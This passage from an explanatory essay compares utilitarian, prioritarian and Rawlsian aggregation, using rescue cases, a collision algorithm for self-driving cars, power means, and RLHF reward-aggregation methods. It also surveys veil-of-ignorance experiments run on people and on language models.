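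When all three options are available, the danger of death in the East makes the fingers irrelevant, and the team should go North. If another team then rescues the person in the East, the first team should go West instead, although nothing has changed in the North or the West. Voorhoeve accepted this result, which violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. He thought the presence of a grave claim can properly affect whether minor claims count.

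He may be right about rescuers, who have to answer to the people actually in need. The result is a bigger problem for a machine with a long list of possible actions, because someone could change its choice by adding an action it would never take.

### Why modest demands conflict

The economists Marc Fleurbaey and Bertil Tungodden explained why a stable compromise is hard to find in *The tyranny of non-aggregation versus the tyranny of aggregation in social choices* (2010). Many people would accept two modest demands. One is that tiny gains to any number of well-off people should not justify a much larger loss for the worst-off. The other is that a tiny gain to the worst-off should not justify substantial losses for an unlimited number of well-off people. Fleurbaey and Tungodden proved that these demands conflict if one also accepts the Pareto principle, the Pigou–Dalton principle and replication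 invariance. Replication invariance means that copying everyone in a population the same number of times does not change the ranking of the options.

We can build the conflict from the example of a small town where one resident has a welfare of 2 and 100 others have 8. Suppose we accept the first demand in this form: raising the welfare of one of the worst-off by 1 is worth a loss of 0.001 for each well-off person, however many there are.

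1. Copy the town a million times, which gives a million badly off people and 100 million well-off people.
2. Raise one of the badly off by 1, at a cost of 0.001 to each of the well-off. By the first demand, this is an improvement.
3. Share that gain equally among all the badly off, so that each has gained a millionth of a unit. By the Pigou–Dalton principle, this does not make things worse.
4. Repeat the second and third steps a thousand times. Each badly off person has now gained 0.001, and each well-off person has lost 1.

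No step made things worse, so the result is at least as good as the starting point. By replication invariance, the same is true of a single town. Raising one resident from 2 to 2.001 therefore makes up for lowering 100 others from 8 to 7. The argument works for any number of well-off residents, and with more copies of the town, the gain could be even smaller. Refusing to let tiny gains add up thus leads to nearly absolute priority for the worst-off.

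Each way of avoiding this conflict has a drawback. Prioritarians and Benthamites give up the first demand and let Jones suffer if the audience is large enough. Rawlsians who apply leximin to every choice give up the second. On Voorhoeve's view, a series of improvements need not add up to an improvement. One could also reject replication invariance, though it would be strange if a policy that was right for one town became wrong for a country made up of copies of that town.

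### Intermediate values of p

If disagreement takes the place of loss, raising p does not satisfy both demands, because the consensus rule adds up disagreements at every finite p. Enough small disagreements will therefore outweigh any particular large one.

Suppose a machine must treat an action as either right (1) or wrong (−1), and picks whichever number has the smaller p-distance from everyone's ratings. One objector rates the action −1, so their disagreement is 2 if the machine treats it as right and 0 if it treats it as wrong. A lukewarm supporter, who rates the action 0.05, is 0.95 from 1 and 1.05 from −1, a difference of only 0.1. For a firm supporter, who rates it 0.5, the difference is 1, half the objector's. The table gives the smallest number of supporters of each kind who would outweigh the objector.

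| p | Lukewarm supporters needed | Firm supporters needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 3 |
| 2 | 21 | 3 |
| 3 | 27 | 3 |
| 5 | 64 | 5 |
| 10 | 995 | 18 |
| 20 | about 457,000 | 316 |
| ∞ | no number is enough | no number is enough |

These figures are further evidence against the claim by Abia Alonso and colleagues that intermediate values of p carry "no risk" of bias. At p = 10, the rule can give too little weight to the majority in one case and to the minority in another. The objector outweighs 17 firm supporters who each have half as much at stake, but is outweighed by 995 people who hardly care. Moving p in either direction reduces one problem and worsens the other, though an intermediate p can still be a sensible choice for a particular group.

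Abia Alonso and colleagues also admit that "finding p is hard", and the table suggests a reason. With p = 10, the objector would win against 900 lukewarm supporters but lose against 1,000. Whoever picks p is therefore deciding how many slight disagreements outweigh a severe one, and needs to know the size of the group to decide sensibly. It would be clearer to choose that number directly, or to protect certain interests regardless of how many people are on the other side.

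### A Rawlsian rule for collisions

The dispute applies directly to self-driving cars. In *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2017), the philosopher Derek Leben proposed a rule for crashes a car can no longer avoid. The car estimates each affected person's chance of survival under every possible manoeuvre, then picks the manoeuvre that gives the person least likely to survive the highest chance. If two manoeuvres tie, it compares the next-lowest chances, as leximin does. Leben argued that self-interested people would agree to this rule if they did not know which position in the crash they would occupy.

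The philosopher Geoff Keeling replied in *Against Leben's Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018). One of his main objections was that the algorithm gives too much weight to the claims of the person least likely to survive. Suppose five people are in danger, and the car can either brake in a straight line or swerve.

| Manoeuvre | Pedestrian's chance of survival | Chance for each of the four others | Expected survivors |
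|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 10% | 95% | 3.90 |
| Swerve | 11% | 12% | 0.59 |

Leben's rule requires the car to swerve, which raises the pedestrian's chance of survival by one percentage point and lowers everyone else's by 83. This applies Hammond's axiom to a case where lives are at stake, and very few people would accept the result.

Rawls's own arguments do not require them to. A crash is not part of the basic structure of society, and a chance of surviving the next two seconds does not show who is least advantaged over a complete life. The parties also cannot appeal to a lack of probabilities, because the algorithm works from estimated chances of survival. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the five would have a 78 per cent chance of survival if the car braked and about 12 per cent if it swerved.

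That figure suggests a better way to apply maximin here. A manufacturer writes one rule for millions of journeys, so it can compare people's overall chances of surviving on the roads under each rule. If everyone were equally likely to be in each position, the rule that saves the most lives would give every person the best chance, so it would be the best rule under both total welfare and maximin.

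In reality, people are not equally likely to be in each position. Someone who cannot afford a car is more often the pedestrian, and a rule that saves the most lives could regularly sacrifice pedestrians to protect groups of passengers. A Rawlsian would have good reason to object to that pattern, while accepting that the car should brake in this case.

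## A different p: averages of welfare in the training of AI systems

Economists and AI researchers also average people's welfare with a formula that has a parameter called p, but it is not the same p as in the consensus rule. Higher scores are better in this formula because it averages welfare levels, whereas lower scores are better in the consensus rule because it adds up disagreements. Setting p = ∞ makes the consensus rule Rawlsian, but it makes the welfare formula count only the best-off person, which is the reverse of Rawls's view.

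### Power means

Suppose n people have positive welfare levels w₁ to wₙ. Their power mean is

( (w₁^p + w₂^p + … + wₙ^p) / n )^(1/p)

where the exponent is the power-mean p. At 1 this is the ordinary mean, which ranks options as total welfare does if the population is fixed. As the exponent approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, which is the nth root of all the levels multiplied together. Economists call this Nash welfare, after the mathematician John Nash, whose solution to bargaining problems maximises a product of gains. At minus infinity the power mean is the lowest level, so choosing the option with the highest score is maximin.

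The table compares two options for three people.

| Power-mean p | Option A: 10, 10, 1 | Option B: 6, 6, 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (mean) | 7.00 | 5.67 |
| 0.5 | 5.96 | 5.66 |
| 0.25 | 5.32 | 5.65 |
| 0 (geometric mean) | 4.64 | 5.65 |
| −1 | 2.50 | 5.63 |
| −∞ (minimum) | 1.00 | 5.00 |

Option B's score hardly changes at first because its three levels are close together, while Option A's score falls quickly. The ranking switches at a power-mean p of about 0.38.

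Even specialists can confuse the two infinities. *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues, 2024) describes the power mean as egalitarian at both plus and minus infinity, which must be a slip. *Optimal Voting* (Armstrong and Mattei, 2026) instead calls it egalitarian or Rawlsian at minus infinity and "maximax" at plus infinity.

The British economist Anthony Atkinson brought this parameter into the study of inequality in 1970. He applied it to incomes and wrote it as ε, the degree of inequality aversion, which is 1 minus the power-mean p. On his approach, the power mean of an unequal distribution is the income that would be just as good if everybody had it. If Option A's figures were incomes and ε were 1, that income would be 4.64. The arithmetic mean is 7, so society could give up 34 per cent of its income in return for equality and be no worse off. The parameter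 also determines how much more a small gain counts when it goes to a poorer person. If Ann has half as much as Bob, an extra pound for Ann counts twice as much as one for Bob when ε is 1, and four times as much when ε is 2.

A Benthamite can accept a positive ε for incomes, because an extra pound usually does more good for a poor person than for a rich one. A positive ε for welfare itself expresses prioritarianism. For example, the version of prioritarianism that adds up the square roots of people's welfare ranks options by the power mean with p = 0.5.

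Kenneth Arrow pointed out in a 1973 discussion of Rawls that maximin is the limit of such formulas as the aversion ε grows without bound. The maximin formula can therefore be described as an extreme form of utilitarianism. But Rawls did not base the difference principle on extreme aversion, and no value of ε gives basic liberties priority over income.

### Why powers, and why zero matters

Many other adjustments would also give priority to the worse off. *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning* (2024) sets out the axioms that lead to powers. Separability and continuity require ranking options by a sum of adjusted welfare levels. If multiplying everyone's welfare by the same number must never change the ranking, the adjustment has to be a power or a logarithm. The Pigou–Dalton principle then excludes exponents above 1, which would reward taking welfare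 from the worse off to give to the better off. Further axioms about the size of the average, such as the requirement that it double when everyone's welfare doubles, turn the sum of powers into a power mean.

Multiplying everyone's welfare by the same number doesn't change the ranking by geometric mean, but adding the same number can, as it did with square roots of welfare. Placing the zero of the welfare scale 10 units lower adds 10 to every level. The geometric means then become 16.4 for Option A and 15.7 for Option B, so Option A ranks higher. The rankings by mean and by minimum don't change.

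According to a table in *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (2024), every power mean except the arithmetic mean, the minimum and the maximum needs a meaningful zero as well as comparable gains and levels. Income has such a zero, but it is hard to say what kind of life has exactly zero welfare.

For cases where people supply only rankings, Armstrong and Mattei worked out which voting rule gives the highest expected power mean, assuming many voters whose utilities come independently from the same distribution. For any finite exponent, the best rule gives a fixed number of points for each place in a voter's ranking. With three candidates and utilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, first, second and third place get 1, ½ and 0 points for the mean, and 1, ⅔ and 0 for the geometric mean. For the minimum, the best points are 1, 1 and 0, which elects the candidate whom the fewest voters rank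 last. Lowering the power-mean p therefore makes it more important to avoid last places and less important to win first places.

### The two conventions compared

Apart from a factor that depends only on the number of people, the consensus rule's score is also a power mean, but of disagreements instead of welfare. *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning* (Cousins, 2021) introduced the word "malfare" for an average of losses that a system should minimise, and derived exponents of 1 or more for it. A higher exponent gives large losses more weight, just as a lower exponent in an average of welfare gives low levels more weight.

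| | Consensus rule | Power mean of welfare |
|---|---|---|
| What it combines | Distances from the consensus | Welfare levels |
| Aim | Lowest score | Highest score |
| Usual range of the exponent | 1 to ∞ | 1 down to −∞ |
| Called Benthamite or utilitarian | 1 | 1 |
| Called Rawlsian | ∞ | −∞ |
| Best-known value in between | 2, which gives the mean judgement | 0, the geometric mean |

If each person's welfare is a constant c minus their distance from the consensus, as assumed earlier, the two scales correspond at their ends but not in between. Suppose nine people rate an action 0 and one rates it 1. The consensus rule at p = 2 gives 0.10, whatever c is. Maximising the geometric mean of welfare also gives 0.10 if c is 1, but it gives 0 if c is 2. When c is 2, the power-mean p has to fall below about −2.2 before the dissenter has any effect.

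The reason is that the two formulas treat the first small loss differently. Moving the consensus 0.01 away from the nine people adds only 0.0001 to each of their squared distances, so the consensus rule at p = 2 barely penalizes this step. In a power mean, a small loss has a non-negligible effect even when the person has lost nothing yet, and nine people take that loss. How their combined effect compares with the effect of the dissenter's gain depends on c, so no conversion between the two exponents works in every case.

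### What pooled comparisons add up to

Companies cannot write down a formula for a good answer from a language model, so they estimate one from human choices. Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Engineers then fit a reward model, a neural network that gives every response a number, so that the gaps between the numbers predict the annotators' choices. In the standard formula, the probability that someone picks a response with reward r over one with reward s is 1/(1 + e^(s − r)). A gap of 0 predicts an even split, and a gap of 1 predicts that 73 per cent will choose the response with the higher reward. Engineers then train the language model to produce responses with high rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Engineers usually pool the choices of many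 annotators as if one person had made them all.

Aouad and colleagues use Harsanyi's theorem to defend average utility as the target, but they show that pooling people's comparisons can favour a response that lowers it. Suppose 70 per cent of people gain 1 from a blunt response compared with a tactful one, and the other 30 per cent lose 10. The average effect of the blunt response is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 10 = −2.3, so a Benthamite would reject it. But the majority pick it 73 per cent of the time and the minority almost never do, so it wins about 51 per cent of comparisons and the reward model gives it the higher reward. The result would be the same if the minority lost 1,000 each, because they can do no more than pick the tactful response every time.

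Aouad and colleagues also show that, if the differences between responses follow a bell curve, pooling gives less weight to people who choose consistently. An annotator's weight depends on p(1 − p), where p here is the probability of choosing one of the responses. This product is 0.25 for someone who chooses at random and about 0.01 for someone who picks the same response 99 per cent of the time. The weight falls as the preference it multiplies gets stronger, so under their assumption the person's influence levels off, whereas in a true sum it would keep growing. Their conclusion that pooling ignores people with extremely strong preferences is therefore too strong.

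Pooling has some merit. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 proof that pooling ranks responses by their Borda count, which in effect measures how often each response would beat the others. Armstrong and Mattei confirm that the Borda count maximizes expected total welfare if people's utilities are independent and evenly spread. Pooling goes wrong mainly when a minority has much more at stake than the majority.

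Aouad and colleagues propose the sign estimator to recover the average. It fits the reward model by checking only whether the response the annotator picked gets the higher reward, without trying to match how often people pick it. They prove that this ranks responses by average utility if people's departures from the average are symmetric, meaning that departures of any given size are equally common in both directions. In a test on simulated people based on real users, the estimator reduced disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12 to 8 per cent.

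But the sign estimator would also choose the blunt response, because that response wins 51 per cent of comparisons. A method that follows the majority gives Bentham's answer when preferences are symmetric, because the majority then prefers the response with the higher total welfare. If preferences are not symmetric, the method can fail in the same cases as ordinary pooling. Aouad and colleagues acknowledge that no method can recover the average from such data in every case.

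### Training for the group a model serves worst

An alternative is to stop averaging across groups. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) argue in *MaxMin-RLHF* that no single reward model can represent groups with conflicting preferences. They fit a separate reward model for each group and train the language model to maximise the average reward of the worst-off group, with the usual penalty for moving away from the original model. They took the maximin objective from social choice theory, where it is known as the egalitarian rule.

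Suppose brief answers have an average reward of 8 among experts and 2 among beginners, while detailed answers have 5 among experts and 4 among beginners. If 90 per cent of users are experts, brief answers have the higher average over all users, 7.4 against 4.9. The max-min objective favours detailed answers, because their lowest group average is 4 and that of brief answers is 2.

This conclusion depends on comparing reward levels between groups, but the annotators' choices do not determine those levels. Only gaps between rewards affect the predicted choices, so adding 4 to all the beginners' rewards would fit their choices equally well. Brief answers would then have rewards of 8 and 6, detailed answers would have 5 and 8, and the max-min objective would favour brief answers. Anyone who trains a model for the worst-off group therefore needs to justify where they set each group's zero. Adding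 up rewards avoids this problem because it only requires gains to be comparable.

The worst-off group in this method is the one whose preferences the language model satisfies least. This may be a group of rich people with unusual tastes, so max-min training is no more Rawlsian than the consensus rule at p = ∞ unless the reward happens to be lower for people who are more disadvantaged overall. Averaging within groups can also hide an individual whose preferences the model satisfies poorly.

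### Minimum levels of welfare for individuals

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, extend this approach from groups to individuals. They also set each person's zero point as the welfare that person would get from a system that picks between two options by tossing a coin. If one option is worth 4 more to someone than the other, and the system picks it 75 per cent of the time, that person's welfare is 4 × (0.75 − 0.5) = 1. Negative welfare means the system is worse for the person than a coin toss.

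They assume that a person's utility is a weighted sum of features of each option, such as how long a patient has waited for a kidney. A system's effect on everyone then reduces to one list of numbers, its "impact", which records how far its choices favour each feature. A person's welfare is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by the weight that person gives the feature. Welfare depends on the system's internal parameters in a complicated way, but it is linear in the impact, so finding the system with the greatest total welfare is a linear programming problem.

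A designer can then maximise total welfare while guaranteeing everyone a minimum. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that this has the same effect as maximising a weighted total that gives extra weight to people who would otherwise fall below their minimum. Guaranteeing everyone the highest possible minimum gives the max-min result. Among the systems that achieve it, the method picks the one with the greatest total welfare, which avoids the needless losses that the consensus rule can cause at p = ∞.

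Guaranteeing that nobody does worse than under a coin toss can greatly reduce average welfare. Suppose a system faces only one question, and 99 people each gain 1 if it answers yes while one person loses 1. To protect that person, the system can answer yes at most half the time, so the other 99 do no better than under a coin toss. With many questions, the system can often compensate that person on another question that matters more to them.

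Wojtowicz and colleagues also find that pooled RLHF has the same average effect on welfare as picking a random annotator for each question and answering as that person would. This holds under their linear model if the mix of questions is the same in training and in use. If annotators choose without error and each is equally likely to judge any question, pooled RLHF becomes what economists call a random dictatorship. It gives nobody a reason to lie about their preferences, but it can reduce total welfare because it ignores how strong those preferences are.

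They tested the framework on real people's choices in four domains. The table shows how often the linear model correctly predicted choices outside its training data, the average gap between the majority's and minority's shares, and how much of the maximum total welfare a random dictatorship loses.

| Domain | Choices predicted | Average majority margin | Welfare lost by random dictatorship |
|---|---|---|---|
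| Kidney allocation | 87.8% | 0.66 | 15.7% |
| Responses from language models | 74.5% | 0.60 | 26.0% |
| Charitable food distribution | 79.5% | 0.52 | 31.0% |
| Trolley problems | 60.1% | 0.41 | 41.8% |

A margin of 0.66 is equivalent to an average split of 83 to 17. The loss is smallest for kidneys, where people mostly agree about which features count in a patient's favour but disagree about how much. The trolley problems, which ask whom a vehicle should spare, divide people more sharply. But the trolley figures deserve little weight, because the fitted model's average log loss was 1.005, worse than the 0.693 it would have got by giving each option a probability of one half.

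The results on minimum levels come mainly from 2,387 annotators in five countries who compared responses from language models. Maximizing total welfare, pooled RLHF and random dictatorship each left some annotators worse off than a coin toss would have. Minimum levels prevented this but lowered average welfare, and higher minimums lowered it more. Most of the loss was due to a few people with unusual preferences, and everyone else would have been better off if those people had been removed from the data set. A few people can also have this effect under the consensus rule at p = ∞, but here the designer can lower the minimum to limit the loss.

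These experiments illustrate how the objectives differ, but they do not measure how well people's lives go. Respondents chose between kidney patients but were not the patients themselves. If the system follows most respondents and disappoints one who wanted to favour younger patients, the calculation counts that respondent as harmed but leaves out a patient who dies without a kidney. The method also infers how strongly people care from how consistently they choose, so a careful annotator with mild views may appear to have intense ones. It best suits the comparisons of language-model responses, because annotators there judge something they might use themselves.

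### Weights by rank, and a geometric mean

Generalised Gini welfare gives more weight to the worse-off without ignoring everybody else. It sorts people from worst-off to best-off, multiplies each person's welfare by a decreasing weight, and adds the results. Equal weights give the mean, and putting all the weight on the worst-off person gives the minimum. For two options with welfare levels 10, 10, 1 and 6, 6, 5, and weights that sum to 1, the second option ranks higher only when the worst-off person's weight exceeds one half.

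Moving everyone's zero by the same amount does not change how this rule ranks the options, because it changes every option's score equally. That is an advantage over the geometric mean when nobody can say which life has zero welfare. But the rule is not separable, because a person whom the choice does not affect can change other people's places in the order, and so their weights.

*Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies generalised Gini welfare to agents that have already learned to maximise a total reward. These agents are not language models, and the method does not retrain them. The total reward must be divisible into parts, such as one for each group of users. A separate network estimates how each possible action would affect Gini welfare, and the method raises or lowers that action's probability accordingly. The network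 also needs a record of past rewards, because the fairest next action depends on who has received least so far. The paper reports large improvements in Gini welfare across several domains, with the agents' original performance mostly intact.

Siddique and colleagues apply the formula to the rewards each person can expect, not to the rewards people end up with. As in Harsanyi's theorem, tossing a coin to decide whether Ann or Bob gets 10 therefore scores as highly as giving each of them 5 for certain. They consider this necessary for treating people fairly. It is reasonable when the same people face the toss many times and their luck evens out, but harder to defend for a single toss.

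Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *GTALIGN*, use the geometric mean to train language models. They give each response one score for the user's welfare and another for the model's, and use the square root of their product as the reward. Scores of 0.8 and 0.2 have a mean of 0.5 but a geometric mean of 0.4, so a response that scores 0.45 on both earns a higher reward despite its lower mean. Zhu and colleagues preferred the geometric mean to adding the scores because it is zero if either score is zero, and because raising the lower score increases it more than raising the higher score by the same amount.

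The name "welfare" is misleading here. The model's score is 40 per cent answer quality, 20 per cent suitable length, and 40 per cent whether it reasons in the required format and constructs a good table of payoffs. The geometric mean therefore balances two sets of engineering goals, and it does not support the idea that fairness between people requires a power-mean p of 0. The training raised this combined score by 7.2 per cent over the comparison methods. Users' satisfaction rose by 11.3 per cent in a separate study, which is more informative because the system was not training directly on their ratings.

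### Inferring the power-mean p from decisions

In all these methods, a designer chooses the objective. Pardeshi and colleagues instead try to infer it from past decisions. Their motivating example is the Covid-19 pandemic, when American health officials decided whether to close schools and restaurants. If the officials were trying to maximise some power mean of people's welfare, we should be able to infer which one from their decisions.

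Suppose an official chooses welfare levels of 6, 6 and 5 over 10, 10 and 1. If everyone has equal weight, the official's power-mean p must be below about 0.38. If the official also chooses 8, 8 and 2 over 4, 4 and 3, p must be above about −1.5, because a lower value would favour the option with the higher minimum. Further decisions would narrow the range.

The method needs an estimate of every affected person's welfare under each option, and either the official's numerical score for each option or a record of which option the official chose from each pair. Pardeshi and colleagues prove that when the weights are known and the data are pairwise choices, the amount of data required grows only with the logarithm of the number of people, because only one number is unknown. When the weights are unknown, it grows slightly faster than the number of people. The method can tolerate some mistaken or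 inconsistent choices.

When the weights are unknown, a single decision can have more than one explanation. An official who chose 6, 6 and 5 might be maximising a weighted total, with more than half of the weight on the third person. Decisions in which somebody else is worst off are needed to distinguish this favouritism from concern for the worst-off. If the official also chooses 6, 5 and 6 over 10, 1 and 10, no single weighted total can explain both choices, because two people cannot each have more than half the weight.

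Pardeshi and colleagues tested the method with data from an American non-profit that sends donated food to hundreds of organisations. An earlier project had estimated how much each of 18 donors, volunteers, staff members and recipients valued sending food to each organisation. The researchers picked a power-mean p and a set of weights, used them to simulate noisy decisions, and checked whether the method could recover them. They set p to 2.72, which favours the better-off, in one test and to −1.62 in another. The estimates improved with more data and less noise, but negative values were harder to recover from pairwise choices, probably because changing a negative exponent has less effect on the predictions. The results show that the method can recover a power-mean p when one exists, but not that real officials use one.

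Like the power mean, the method depends on where the analyst places the zero of the welfare scale. If the zero were 10 units lower, the official's choice of 6, 6 and 5 would become 16, 16 and 15 over 20, 20 and 11. That implies a power-mean p below about −1.1 instead of below 0.38, so the same decision would make the official look much more Rawlsian.

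## Which principle people choose

Rawls and Harsanyi disagreed about what people would choose if they did not know their own place in society, and both tried to settle the question by argument. In the 1980s, political scientists began asking real people.

### Groups of five behind a veil

*Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice* (Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey, 1987) describes experiments testing whether groups would agree unanimously on a principle for distributing income, and whether they would choose the difference principle. *Choosing Justice* (Frohlich and Oppenheimer, 1992) reports these experiments and their follow-ups, 98 sessions in all, at three North American universities and one in Warsaw.

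In the basic version, five students learned about four principles: maximise the lowest income, maximise the average income, maximise the average above a guaranteed floor, or maximise the average while limiting the gap between the highest and lowest incomes. They practised alone by choosing a principle, drawing an income class at random, and receiving $1 for every $10,000 of that class's yearly income. Then they discussed the principles as a group, for about 25 minutes on average, and voted by secret ballot. If all five agreed, the researchers picked an income distribution that fitted the principle and gave each student a random place in it. Otherwise, the researchers picked a distribution at random.

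Of the 98 groups, 81 chose a principle.

| Principle | Groups | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average with a guaranteed floor | 63 | 78% |
| Highest average | 10 | 12% |
| Highest average with a limited gap | 7 | 9% |
| Highest floor | 1 | 1% |

These figures include results from versions of the experiment that the researchers expected to make people more cautious, such as one that gave each student a $40 credit, which the group's choice could reduce. In the discussions, students worried about hunger and crime, but also about removing the incentive to work. One who hoped to be rich said, "I don't want the feeling that there are people hungry."

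The result counts against maximin, since almost every group could have had the highest floor and turned it down. In North America the floors they set were modest, averaging between $10,000 and $11,500 a year, slightly above the poverty line of the time, though in Warsaw the average was nearly $20,000. Depending on the size of the floor, this principle can give the same answer as either of its rivals. In the earlier example of three schemes of pay and taxation, a floor of £20,000 selects steep inequality, which has the highest average, while a floor of £25,000 selects moderate inequality, as the difference principle does.

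The evidence against Bentham is weaker, because the students rejected maximising average income, a principle few utilitarians would defend. Harsanyi predicted that people would maximise expected utility instead, and an income floor may raise total welfare if an extra pound does more good for a poor person than for a rich one.

Rawls could object that the students had only a few dollars at stake, whereas his parties choose the terms of a whole life. But the most popular principle closely resembles the rival he found hardest to dismiss, which guarantees everyone a minimum. The requirement of unanimity may also have helped this principle, because five people who disagree about inequality can agree on a guaranteed minimum more easily than on either extreme.

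### Choosing a principle for an AI assistant

Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, removed the middle options and had people choose between two principles. They recruited 2,508 people for five online studies of a game in which four players harvest trees from fields of unequal density. Each participant played with three bots, which the researchers presented as people in four of the studies. Participants chose whether an AI assistant should collect as many trees as possible, which meant working in the dense fields, or help the most disadvantaged players. The paper calls the second principle prioritarian but describes it as raising the lowest harvest, so it is closer to maximin.

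Some participants chose behind the veil, before learning which field was theirs, and the rest chose afterwards. The odds ratio in the table compares the odds of choosing to help the disadvantaged in these two conditions. If 40 per cent of people who knew their field made that choice, an odds ratio of 2.6 would correspond to about 63 per cent of those behind the veil.

| Study | Participants | Version | Odds ratio |
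|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Written description | 9.3 |
| 2 | 890 | Larger repeat of study 1 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 891 | Real-time game | 2.2 |
| 4 | 253 | Participants knew the others were bots | 4.5 |
| 5 | 235 | Principles labelled only "A" and "B" | No significant effect |

The large studies are the better guide because study 1's estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2.7 to 37.6. People in study 5 still saw bar charts of the outcomes, so phrases such as "most disadvantaged" may have produced part of the effect in the other studies. However, a study of this size could also have missed a modest effect. Gabriel and McKee (2023) overstate the paper's findings when they write in *How can we build human values into AI?* that the pattern appeared in all five versions.

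Weidinger and colleagues also asked participants why they had made their choices. Among people behind the veil in study 1, mentioning fairness accounted for 51 per cent of the variation in choices, attitudes to risk for 6.5 per cent, and politics for at most 2.5 per cent. The researchers conclude that the veil works mainly by making people think about fairness, rather than by making them cautious. This is plausible, but participants gave their reasons after the harvest, and people who have just helped the disadvantaged are likely to call that fair. The veil also had an effect in study 4, where there was nobody else to treat fairly.

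An earlier experiment gives better evidence that caution is only part of the explanation. In 2010 the economist Hannah Schildberg-Hörisch found that people behind a veil gave the worst-off more priority when their decision affected others than when it affected only themselves. But only 13.7 per cent of her participants behaved as the difference principle requires.

To see whether choices would last, Weidinger and colleagues gave each participant a new field and asked which principle they would want in another round. In study 2, among people who had chosen to help the disadvantaged but would now gain from switching, 66 per cent of those who had chosen behind the veil kept their principle, compared with 30 per cent of those who had known their position. Among people who had chosen the largest harvest and would now gain from switching, the figures were 29 and 33 per cent. The veil therefore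 made support for the worst-off more durable, but not support for the largest harvest. However, the extra round was hypothetical, so participants lost no harvest by keeping their principle.

These results are compatible with those of Frohlich and Oppenheimer. Most people behind a veil of ignorance choose to help the worst-off when the two pure principles are the only options, but almost nobody chooses maximin when a guaranteed floor is also an option.

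In 2019 the psychologist Karen Huang and her colleagues tested a different veil, asking people to imagine an equal chance of being anyone affected by a decision, as Harsanyi's observer does. This made them more likely to favour the greater good. Even without a veil, the overwhelming majority of respondents to *The Intensive Care Lifeboat*, a survey about rationing in neonatal care, sent a lifeboat to five people rather than one. Taurek would have tossed a coin. Total welfare and leximin both favour saving the five, so the survey does not show which principle people accept.

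### Adding or multiplying

*Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024) compared a summing rule with a rule from contractualism, the view that a fair arrangement is one that everybody affected could agree to. The contractualist rule picks the option with the highest Nash product, which is everyone's benefits multiplied together. This ranks options in the same order as the geometric mean. In one scenario, three groups of 33 people would save money on each medical visit. These were the two leading proposals, with savings in dollars.

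| Proposal | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 1 | 101 | 101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Three | 51 | 51 | 51 | 153 | 132,651 |

The summing rule picks proposal two. The Nash product picks proposal three, because a group that gets almost nothing lowers the whole product. Another option does worse under both rules.

American adults recruited online picked the "best compromise" in each scenario. Some saw charts that represented the sum as area or the product as volume. The table shows how often people made each choice when the two rules disagreed, and how often they picked the favoured proposal when the rules agreed.

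| Charts shown | Chose the product's proposal | Chose the sum's proposal | Correct when the rules agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area (sum) | 76% | 12% | 73% |
| Volume (product) | 67% | 18% | 64% |
| Both | 73% | 11% | 76% |
| None | 54% | 17% | 42% |

Guessing among three proposals would give 33 per cent, so people without charts found even the easy cases hard. Oddly, the chart meant to show the sum produced the most support for the product.

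People clearly preferred the product to the sum, but this is weaker evidence for the Nash product itself. In these scenarios every benefit was 1, 51 or 101, and the groups were equal in size. With these values, the product ranks every pair of proposals as leximin does. If one proposal's lowest benefit is 1, its product is at most 10,201, while any proposal with a lowest benefit of 51 has a product of at least 132,651. When the lowest benefits tie, the second-lowest benefits determine the ranking in the same way. Moore and colleagues also report a strong preference for the product over maximin, but this preference can come only from ties under maximin or from a second set of scenarios with benefits anywhere from 1 to 101.

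The question may also have influenced the answers, because someone could think proposal two is the better policy but proposal three is the better compromise. Like the geometric mean, the product also depends on where zero is set. If every group already saved $100 a visit, the product would favour proposal two.

The two rules often agree. Moore and colleagues found that the rules gave different answers for 15 per cent of cases in a large data set of everyday moral dilemmas and under 1 per cent of cases from a survey about self-driving cars.

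Most of these experiments involve sharing out money, time or trees, so a Benthamite can explain a preference for equality by diminishing marginal utility. Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025), in *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*, asked a representative sample of 300 people in the UK to judge uncertain outcomes described in terms of life satisfaction, for themselves and for others. People were averse to inequality in life satisfaction itself, regardless of their politics. This makes the Benthamite explanation harder to defend, though a Benthamite could still answer that a step from 2 to 3 on a satisfaction scale is a larger gain in welfare than a step from 8 to 9.

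### Language models in the same experiments

Moore and colleagues also tested the June 2023 version of GPT-4. Its answers favoured the product over the sum, as people's did, but on the fixed-number scenarios where both rules agreed, it did no better than chance in three of the four chart conditions. That result is now mainly of historical interest.

*Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025) compared how people and models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet divide goods. People tended to minimise inequality, while the models rarely equalised outcomes unless the division had some other merit. The models did choose maximin divisions, but preferred those that also left nobody envying another person's share. In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025), 20 models assigned tasks to members of a simulated community. Most favoured total productivity even though this produced severe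 inequality, but limits on answer length or a little social pressure easily changed their decisions.

In *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)*, Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026) repeated Frohlich and Oppenheimer's experiment with groups of AI agents. They compared the agents with 34 of the original human groups, then changed the agents' underlying models and the language of their personas.

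| Groups | Highest floor | Highest average | Average with floor | Average with limited gap | No agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 human groups | 1 | 1 | 23 | 2 | 7 |
| 33 AI groups, main test | 0 | 1 | 29 | 0 | 3 |
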